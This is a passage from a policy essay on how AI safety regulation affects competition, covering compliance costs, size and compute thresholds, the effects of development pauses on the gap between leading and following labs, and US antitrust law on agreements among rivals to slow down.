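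The EU's rules are less generous to small developers because the compute threshold is lower, at 10^25 calculations, and the duties above it apply regardless of revenue. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a model that large at tens of millions of euros, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The AI Act does offer small companies some simplified procedures. According to Grant Thornton's *The EU Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has proposed extending these to "small mid-caps", companies that are too big to count as small businesses but still far from large.

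### What the rules cost

The most detailed estimate for large models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the strictest version under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra employees for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, plus outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system. The table adds up these costs and compares the total with what a developer would have to invest to build the model, including buying the chips.

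| Calculations used in training | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment grows 33-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the compliance cost less than doubles. As a share of investment, the cost is about 19 times higher for the smallest developer in the table than for the largest, so Ng and LeCun are right that such a rule weighs more on smaller developers. But even the smallest developer pays little more than 1% of its investment, and it seems very unlikely that a developer with €60 million to spend on a model would give up because of another €0.8 million.

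The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and some of its choices make the burden look light. The choice with the largest effect is counting the full price of the chips in the training cost, although a developer can use them again for its next model. The Commission's figure for a model at 10^25 is tens of millions of euros, much less than the €234 million in the table. If training costs €50 million, compliance comes to about 2% of it, nearly five times The Future Society's figure. The Future Society's estimate also covers mainly testing and documentation. It leaves out the cost of fixing the problems that the tests reveal, and of security beyond what a developer already has. That extra security could be expensive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a RAND scale with five levels of protection for model weights, and reports that no company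 had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Official European cost figures mostly concern the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which are products used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, rather than its rules for the largest models. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as reported by The Future Society, estimated €20,000 to €30,000 for one system's technical documentation and about €330,000 for a quality management system. In 2024 Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article published by Ng's DeepLearning.AI. The article notes that the EU's code of practice gives no figure for the largest models and mentions only that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

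By the German estimate, a start-up with $3 million in revenue would have to spend a fifth of it on compliance. This is a serious burden, but it comes from regulating applications, as LeCun would prefer. His approach could easily cost small companies more to comply with than a law on frontier models, because many small companies build applications and very few train frontier models.

American figures show the same contrast. Rinehart reports that California's economists expected the state's new privacy rules on automated decisions to cost businesses about $835 million in the first year, and that the underlying privacy law covers 52,326 businesses. The proposed federal rule on frontier models, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report quarterly on training plans, security and safety tests.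 The Commerce Department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 "well-resourced" companies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. The executive order behind the proposal has since been rescinded.

Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told the department that 5,000 hours was far too low. They may have been right, since official estimates of paperwork are often poor. In a 2018 review of 200 such estimates, cited by Rinehart, the Government Accountability Office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

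For a second opinion, Rinehart asked three language models to estimate the work as a compliance officer would. For the federal rule, Claude's answer was 1,140 hours in the first year, Grok's was 380 and ChatGPT's was 280. Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) repeats the exercise for an early version of New York's law, which included regular outside audits. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. These estimates are weak evidence, because the models had no records of actual compliance work and disagreed widely. But even the highest answer gives the objection little support, since 2,810 hours at $200 an hour cost about $560,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that New York counts as large.

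Some duties, such as incident reporting, cost a developer almost nothing until an incident occurs, according to Bommasani and colleagues. They add that officials can ask for less detail when the incident is minor.

Anthropic's contract with Accenture for embedded evaluators works out at $200 million a year, which would be 40% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators and pay less, and nobody has proposed that every developer buy the same service. But if governments made embedded evaluation compulsory, as Amodei wants, the fixed-cost objection would be much stronger against it than against the disclosure laws now in force.

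### Companies just below a line

An exemption gives a company that is about to lose it a reason to stop growing. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, measured this effect in France, where labour law becomes much more demanding once a company has 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. An unusually large number of French companies have just under 50 employees.

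In their model, a company that innovates successfully gains a new product line and needs more staff, which can push a company with 48 employees past the 50-employee threshold. The data fit this account, with the share of innovative companies dropping sharply just below 50 employees. Since those companies might differ from others for unrelated reasons, Aghion and colleagues also examined how companies responded to growing demand in their export markets. Companies normally innovate more when demand grows, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

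Aghion and colleagues then used the model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. They found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The rules also reduced welfare by at least as much as a 2.2% cut in consumption would. Most of the loss came from companies that innovated less once they reached a certain size, and relatively little from companies that stayed small or never started. An exemption thus protects companies below the size threshold, but the prospect of losing it and the burden above the threshold make growth less rewarding.

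The harm was confined to incremental innovation. Aghion and colleagues found no negative effect on radical patents, whether they identified them by how often later patents cited them or by how new their wording was. A company that has to cross the threshold anyway would rather cross it by a wide margin, so it has no reason to give up its most ambitious projects. If the same holds in AI, thresholds should not prevent breakthroughs, but they could discourage the many small improvements that make models cheaper and more reliable.

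The revenue threshold in California and New York probably has a much weaker effect than France's 50-employee threshold. A French manufacturer may stay close to 50 employees for decades, and the extra duties cost it a noticeable part of its profits every year. A successful AI developer can double its revenue in a year, and would be foolish to turn away customers at $490 million in revenue to save perhaps $1 million in compliance costs.

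A compute line is easier to stay below, since a developer chooses the size of its training run. It could stop at 9 × 10^25 calculations and avoid the American laws. Heim and Koessler do not see this as much of a loophole, because a model trained with less computing is generally less capable and therefore less dangerous. The public would lose some of the larger model's benefits but also face less of the risk the law addresses. The distortion is more worrying in Europe, where a company with little revenue can reach the line, and where crossing it brings heavier duties and possibly large fines.

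### Cheaper computing and a fixed line

A compute threshold also covers more developers over time, because improving chips make the same number of calculations cheaper each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses a forecast in which chips become 1.65 times as efficient annually. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $22 million in three years. The compliance cost would not fall with it, so its share of the training budget would more than quadruple.

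In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations and two above 10^26. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148), with the numbers growing faster each year. To make these forecasts, they projected the total computing power used for AI and divided it among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023.

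These are counts of models, and one company can release several. Some of the models are also likely to be Chinese ones that their developers never offer in Europe or America. But Kumar and Manning note that the EU's rules may extend to companies that modify a covered model, which would add many more. This especially concerns entrants, which often start with someone else's open-weight model.

The revenue threshold solves most of this problem in California and New York. A start-up that can afford 10^26 calculations in 2028 will have to publish a report with each model, but it won't need a safety plan until it earns $500 million. A spending threshold like the one in S.B. 1047 would work even better for entrants, because training runs would eventually fall below it as they get cheaper. The EU has neither, although the Commission can change its compute threshold. New York's regulators can also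 write new rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the technology and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of only 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. This design is better for competition because it always covers the companies with the largest budgets and stops covering the others as the frontier advances.

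A moving threshold is not clearly better for safety. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it is far behind the frontier and the threshold no longer covers it. Heim and Koessler add that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. They also give reasons to raise it, including the growing burden on companies with modest resources. Legislators can't fully satisfy both concerns with one threshold. If small developers become able to train dangerous models, a law that exempts those developers will also exempt some dangerous models.

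### Waiting for permission

The estimates above are for rules that require a developer to do some work but let it release its model when it likes. An approval rule also makes the developer wait, which can cost far more than the work. Belfield describes how today's requirements could gradually turn into approval rules. A developer that now notifies the government of a large training run might later have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get permission before starting. A developer that now shares its test results might later need a regulator's agreement to release the model, and the regulator could first demand more tests, safeguards or training.

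Belfield thinks compliance would still be a small fraction of development costs, because developers already assess risks before a large training run and would only have to share their assessment. This is plausible for the paperwork, but delays also cost money. If a company has invested the €2 billion in the last row of The Future Society's table and its capital costs 10% a year, each month of waiting costs it about €17 million, 12 times the entire compliance cost in that row.

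A leader can reduce this loss by using its chips to serve customers of its existing models while it waits. An entrant with no earlier model has no such customers. It could rent out its chips, but it would still have to pay its researchers. If it spends $5 million a month and has $50 million in the bank, a six-month review uses up $30 million of that. The leader may lose more money in total from the same delay because it has more sales, but the delay is much less likely to bankrupt it.

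Uncertainty also favours large companies. If a regulator rejects one application in ten, a company that submits ten models can expect to lose one, whereas a company with a single model has a 10% chance of losing everything. Investors will want a higher return for that risk. Unclear rules have a similar effect even when nobody needs permission. Peukert and colleagues point out that courts usually take years to settle what a new law means, and that companies found it very hard to predict how European authorities would calculate fines under the GDPR. One developer surveyed by Janßen and colleagues had removed several small apps "to minimize the risk" in an unclear legal situation.

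Maximum fines can make this worse. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of €15 million even for a small provider, which is 30% of annual turnover for a company that turns over €50 million. The Commission can impose a much smaller fine, but a cautious investor will consider the worst case.

Governments could reduce some of these costs by setting a deadline for each decision, publishing clear criteria and paying for the review themselves. Exempting small developers, which keeps the cost of disclosure rules low, would be harder under an approval rule. A legislator who excuses a start-up from publishing a safety plan gives up only some information. But an approval rule is meant to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains or releases it, and how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

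## What a pause does to the gap between leaders and followers

Even a rule that costs little to comply with can affect competition if it changes the gap between leading developers and the rest. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, several smaller companies argued that a freeze would lock in the current ranking of AI developers. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report, collected their arguments.

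David Bellamy predicted that an industry-wide freeze would hand most of the market to the company whose model was best when it began. He works as a researcher for the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI tools with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to a slowdown that companies coordinate privately, because it would preserve the advantage of the few labs with the most computing power, capital and distribution. The AI company Perplexity recommended scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer protection agency, said that rivals could end up unable to compete on quality or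 service and have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

Bellamy was talking about a freeze and Frosst about a slowdown, and the two would affect a follower differently.

### A worked example

Suppose each developer's best model has a capability score that normally rises by one point a month. The leader's score is 10 and the follower's is 4, so the follower is six months behind. A government then imposes a restriction for twelve months.

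| Measure | Leader after 12 months | Follower after 12 months | Gap | Months until the follower reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| All development stops | 10 | 4 | 6 | 18 |
| No models above the leader's present level | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Everyone moves at half speed | 16 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Only the leader moves at half speed | 16 | 16 | 0 | 6 |

If all development stops, the gap stays at six units. If the rule bars only models above the leader's present level, the follower keeps training and catches up after six months. If everyone moves at half speed, the gap is still six units, but the follower needs twelve months to cover it instead of six.

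A freeze therefore leaves the gap as it was, but the leader remains the only seller of a level 10 model for 18 months instead of six. This matters to a customer who needs a model that good and no better, such as a law firm that wants reliable contract summaries. Without the freeze, the firm could choose between two suppliers after six months. A customer who always wants the best model available has only one supplier either way, because without the freeze the leader would keep moving ahead.

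Each of these designs has had advocates. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wants to negotiate a freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. Bellamy's objection applies well to this proposal, which is the total stop with no fixed end. The Future of Life Institute proposed a ceiling at the leader's level in its 2023 letter. Amodei's pacing is closest to the half-speed case, although he has not proposed a particular speed.

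Amodei wrote in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Frosst objects to it because it would protect that advantage. Leaders can accept an equal slowdown because it preserves their lead, and followers object to it for the same reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down.

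Anthropic has also slowed down by itself, as in the last row of the table. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the example, the leader would lose a quarter of its lead in six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

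Tech Trenches replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that the company released its products on time during the autumn. But it accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Anthropic doesn't regard such steps as a substitute for an agreement. According to Quartz (2026), it argued in June that a pause by one lab would mainly change who leads the field.

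Amodei's proposed law includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The effect on the gap depends on which models the wait covers. Anthropic's own 14-day wait covers only models that advance the frontier. A law with the same scope would delay the leader but not a follower whose new model only matched what the leader already had. A law that covered every model above a fixed level would delay both.

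### Whether followers were catching up

If everyone normally moves at the same speed, the follower is six units behind after twelve months with or without a freeze. So a freeze can prevent the follower from catching up only if it would otherwise have moved faster than the leader. At 1.5 units a month, for example, the follower would have caught up by the end of the year, but the freeze would leave it six units behind. If the leader is the one moving at 1.5 units a month, the gap would double to 12 units without a freeze, so the freeze keeps the follower from falling further behind.

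Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. That comparison fits Bellamy's institute but is less exact for followers that keep their models closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. According to its *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that this October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

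*How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to estimate that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

On these figures, open-weight followers as a group have been roughly keeping pace or losing a little ground. They were not on course to overtake anyone, so a freeze in 2026 would not have stopped them from doing so. An individual company can do much better than the group, so the average is a poor guide to how much a freeze would hurt that company.

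The leaders may also be about to speed up as AI takes over more of their development work. Anthropic already reports such an effect in *When AI builds itself*, and Quartz gives some of the figures: Claude contributes more than 80% of the new code, and engineers merge eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, since a model can easily write a lot of code nobody needs. But if a better model does make its developer faster, the leader's advantage will grow by itself, and followers have more to fear from an unrestricted race than from a slowdown.

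### What companies keep during a pause

The example represents each company only by its best model. A real leader also has customers, chips, data and unpublished research, and it keeps them during a pause. It can also use the time to prepare its next large training run, as OpenAI could have done during the pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

The case for a ceiling at the leader's level is weaker if companies can keep doing research that they can't use until the ceiling is lifted. Suppose a company at the ceiling makes half its usual research progress. Over twelve months, the leader saves up six units. The follower spends the first six months catching up and saves up three units in the other six. When the pause ends, the leader jumps from 10 to 16 and the follower from 10 to 13, so the ceiling has halved the gap instead of closing it. The leader would do even better if its income let it buy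 many more chips during the pause.

Followers have the advantage that they can copy methods leaders have published, study the leaders' products and hire their staff. Musk's company xAI hired from leaders on a large scale. Most of the 12 men on its founding team in July 2023, who included Musk, had worked at Google or its AI lab DeepMind, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). Copying is very useful under a ceiling, because the follower can immediately train a model with what it has learned, whereas under a total stop it can only read and plan.

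Bellamy's prediction about market share also assumes that most customers want the strongest model, but many do not. Mint's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a September survey of 200 companies which found that open-weight models account for more than a third of the AI text that large companies process, up from 23% a year earlier. These models are cheaper, so their share of spending must be smaller than their share of use. But a follower several months behind can still find plenty of customers, and a freeze would not stop it from cutting prices or building better products around the model it has.

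The Mint article also argues that power is moving from the developers of the best models to Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which own the data centres and have the relationships with business customers. These companies can make money whichever model a customer chooses. If that is right, a freeze might entrench them more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Those two developers expect to spend a combined $1.3 trillion on computing by the end of 2030 and need rapid growth to pay for it. A small developer that depends on a cloud company to reach customers has the distribution problem that Frosst described, whether or not there is a freeze.

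### The opposite suspicion in 2023

When the Future of Life Institute published its letter, many suspected that a pause would help companies that were behind. They mainly suspected Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory. "Elon is behind," the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla said that May, adding that he "80%" suspected Musk of wanting the pause to catch up (Prakash (2023), in *A top venture capitalist says China's ability to take risks*). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, described the attitude as "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up", as quoted in TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI*.

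Musk founded xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, although people often say he founded it afterwards. A Nevada business filing gives 9 March 2023 as the founding date of X.AI Corporation and lists Musk as director (ABS-CBN's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* (2023)). By May the press had reported that he had bought 10,000 graphics processors to build an AI model at Twitter, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk's call to slow AI development is likely a ploy* (2023). He announced xAI publicly on 12 July. Khosla's suspicion is more plausible given that Musk already had an AI company than it would be if he had founded one later.

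The letter's ceiling also suited a company in Musk's position, which could have kept training while OpenAI waited. Six months would probably not have been enough for xAI to catch up, since it released its first model only that November and that model was weaker than GPT-4, but the gap would have been smaller. The same was true of Stability AI, an image-generation company whose chief executive, Emad Mostaque, also signed the letter, as Fortune reported.

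Musk later said he had not expected anyone to agree to the pause (Fortune, 2023). If so, he can't have been relying on it to catch up, but he would probably say the same thing if he had been. His accusers had interests too, since Khosla's firm was an early investor in OpenAI, and Hoffman had sat on OpenAI's board and co-founded a competing start-up, Inflection AI.

The 2023 suspicion that a pause helps followers and the 2026 suspicion that it helps leaders can both be correct, because critics were responding to different measures. A ceiling at the leader's level helps followers, while a total stop or an equal slowdown preserves the leader's position. The claim that "a pause harms competition" is therefore too general to be true or false unless it specifies what the pause would forbid and to whom it would apply.

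Commercial position is also a rather poor guide to what people in the industry want. LeCun opposed the 2023 letter even though it might have helped Meta. Some staff at smaller labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including the chief scientist and others at Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). Musk supported slowing down in 2023, when he was a follower, and supports it again, with reservations, as the owner of one of the companies that smaller rivals now accuse of protecting their lead.

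### How the gap affects the incentive to innovate

*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris, Howitt and Vickers, 2001) presents an influential model of how hard companies work on new technology when they are level with a rival and when one is ahead. In the model, each industry has two competing companies, and the follower must match the leader's technology before it can overtake.

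A company's incentive to innovate is how much one more step would raise its profit. Suppose it earns 10 when it is ahead, 4 when it is level with its rival and 0 when it is behind. A level company gains 10 − 4 = 6 by moving ahead, and a follower one step behind gains 4 − 0 = 4 by drawing level. If competition becomes tougher, so that level companies undercut each other and earn only 1, the gain from moving ahead rises to 9 and the gain from drawing level falls to 1. Tougher competition therefore makes level companies innovate more, to escape each other, and makes followers innovate less. A follower six steps behind has an even weaker incentive, because it must pay for six steps before it can compete on equal terms.

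In the 2001 model, more competition nearly always means faster growth, because companies' desire to escape competition outweighs its discouraging effect on followers. A little imitation also speeds growth, because followers catch up and both companies then work harder. Too much imitation slows growth, since a company has little reason to pay for an advance that its rival will soon get for free.

A ceiling at the leader's level works much like imitation because it lets followers catch up. If governments impose it once, more companies come out of the pause close together, and each has a strong reason to innovate. If companies expected a new ceiling whenever one of them got ahead, a lead would be worth much less and they would invest less in gaining one. A total stop suspends frontier innovation while it lasts and leaves followers as far behind and as discouraged as before.

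Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tested a version of this theory in *Competition and Innovation*, using data on British listed companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. As competition increased, innovation first rose and then fell, in an upside-down U. Their explanation is that moderate competition pushes evenly matched companies to innovate, while very intense competition leaves followers so little to gain from catching up that more industries keep a single leader.

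The finding has not held up well as a general rule. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and Competition: An Unstable Relationship*, re-examined the British data and found that the pattern changed in the early 1980s, around the time the United States set up a specialised court for patent appeals. Once he allowed for that change, innovation rose with competition before it and had no clear relationship with competition afterwards. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited*, found a mildly negative relationship among American manufacturers and suggested that American rivals were further apart technologically than British ones. If he is right, the gap between companies matters much as the model predicts, but a curve based on British manufacturing can't show how much competition is best for AI. Profit margins are also an odd measure of competition in an industry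 where, as Karpf notes, Anthropic had only just had two profitable quarters in a row.

The assumption that followers must first match the leader is doubtful in AI. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews older models of research races, which also allow for leapfrogging, where a follower overtakes the leader without repeating all of its steps. A follower that can do this has less reason to give up. LeCun's new company is trying to leapfrog the leaders with a different design, which he expects to replace language models. A pause that covered only very large training runs would let such a company develop its design on a small scale while preventing the leaders from extending theirs.

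Fudenberg and Koh's own model adds the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. A company keeps advancing as long as the annual percentage gain in profit from further progress exceeds the annual risk of disaster. They assume that this gain is at least as large when the rival is close behind as when it is far behind. Suppose further progress raises profits by 10% a year for a company with no serious rival and by 30% a year for each of two evenly matched companies. The company with no serious rival stops when the risk reaches 10% a year, but the evenly matched companies may continue until it reaches 30%.

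By this reasoning, the ceiling that is best for competition could make the race more dangerous once the ceiling is lifted. In the model, disaster depends only on how advanced the leading company is, so letting the follower catch up adds no risk while the ceiling lasts. In reality it would add some, because a second company with an equally capable AI system might also lose control of it or let thieves copy it.

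## Agreements among rivals to slow down, and antitrust law

If every developer fears a dangerous race but none wants to slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together. Such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. In September 2026, subscribers sued four leading AI companies, alleging that the companies had already made one.

### What customers lose

When the main producers of a good agree to make less of it, customers pay more or go without. An agreement to improve a product more slowly harms customers in a similar way, even if the price stays the same. Suppose an AI subscription costs $20 a month, and each month of progress at full speed makes it worth $1 a month more to the customer. After a year, it is worth $12 a month more. If the companies agree to work at half speed, it is worth only $6 a month more, which leaves the customer as badly off as if they had kept working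 at full speed and raised the price to $26.

AI companies can gain from a joint slowdown even if it makes nobody safer. Much of what a developer earns from a better model comes from taking its rivals' customers. When all of them improve at once, those gains largely cancel out, but each has still paid for the chips and researchers. Slowing down together saves them that money. Rivals who cared nothing about safety might therefore want the same agreement as rivals who feared the technology, and a judge can't easily tell the two apart.

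### The test under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts interpret as unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove an agreement. A company that slows down by itself does not violate Section 1, and neither do companies that slow down at the same time only because each is watching the others.

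If there was an agreement, a court judges it in one of two ways. Fixing prices, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output are illegal *per se*, so the court does not ask whether the agreement did any good. The court judges most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can answer that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

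*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat pacing as a restriction of output, in which case a safety justification probably wouldn't save the agreement. The firm thinks a promise to slow down together looks far worse than a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Existing statutes give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for instance, guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, but it wasn't written for agreements to do less research.

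Courts usually reserve per se treatment for arrangements they know well. An agreement to slow AI research would be new to the courts, so the companies would have a reasonable chance of being judged under the rule of reason instead. But that might not help them much, because the Supreme Court has limited the arguments a defendant can make under that rule.

### Engineers and carmakers

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) limits how rivals can defend such an agreement. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered public safety. The Supreme Court declined to consider whether this was true. It held that the rule of reason concerns only an agreement's effect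 on competition, and that competitors cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

The case for pacing rests on the same argument as the society's defence, that competition makes companies careless and their carelessness endangers the public. One way around the precedent is to show that customers want the added safety, because it is then part of the product's quality, and a court can count better quality as a benefit to competition. A bank, for example, might prefer an agent that has passed an industry-wide test. But the dangers that worry Amodei fall largely on people who are not customers, as the attack on Hugging Face did, and *Professional Engineers* gives a court little room to count the protection of bystanders.

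The other precedent concerns an agreement about the speed of innovation. In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce air pollution from cars. They shared their patents free of charge, so each company had little to gain from being first to invent something. According to the complaint, they also agreed to introduce new equipment on the same date.

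The complaint also alleged that the carmakers had tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices made by outside suppliers, and the carmakers then managed to fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled in October 1969 without admitting guilt and promised not to agree on delays in the future.

Because they settled, no court decided whether the government was right, so the case is weak legal authority. The European Commission did decide such a case in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Leading AI companies also sell in Europe, where an American waiver would not protect them.

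The carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas AI companies would hold back capabilities so that safety research could catch up. That makes an AI slowdown much easier to defend morally, but not easier to supervise. Regulators learned how quickly carmakers could move only because companies outside the agreement moved first, and an agreement among all the AI leaders would leave few outsiders for comparison.

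### Asking for a rule and obeying one

Rivals may lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. The Supreme Court ruled this in 1961 in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*, after railroads had campaigned for laws against the trucking industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, mostly asks the US government to act, so on its own it is fairly safe from antitrust claims.

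This protection does not cover rivals who withhold their work to put pressure on the government. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se, although they wanted a change in the law and many people thought their cause was good. AI companies would run a similar risk if they agreed to stop training until Congress passed a safety law.

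If a valid federal law orders a company to slow down, the company has made no private agreement by complying, so Section 1 does not prohibit it. Informal encouragement from officials does not give companies the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Supreme Court replied that only the authority Congress had provided could give them immunity. If the government only hosted talks among AI companies, as Amodei has suggested it might, the companies could still be liable for what they agreed there.

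### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government did not need to take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting on safety. His chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

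Altman and Amodei were partly discussing different things. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* separates technical warnings from business decisions. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which share antitrust enforcement, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Companies can plausibly share model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques on the same basis. Release dates, spending on training and the pace of innovation are much closer to what a cartel would discuss. Altman is probably right that companies can exchange safety information now, and Amodei is right that agreed limits on the rate of progress would need legal protection.

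That protection would have to be broader than a waiver for conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Antitrust officials responded coolly. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reported that he presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Stanley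 Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming and offered to meet any frontier company with a specific concern, but he also thought existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement among AI companies to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected even to weighing safety against competition under existing law, because *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it and because agencies that accepted safety as an excuse might soon have to accept many others. A third wanted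 frontier AI regulated in advance and opposed both private coordination and an exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies could remove some needless caution. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the agencies are already revising their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, last issued in 2000. But guidance covers only what the agencies will prosecute and does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

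### The subscribers' lawsuit

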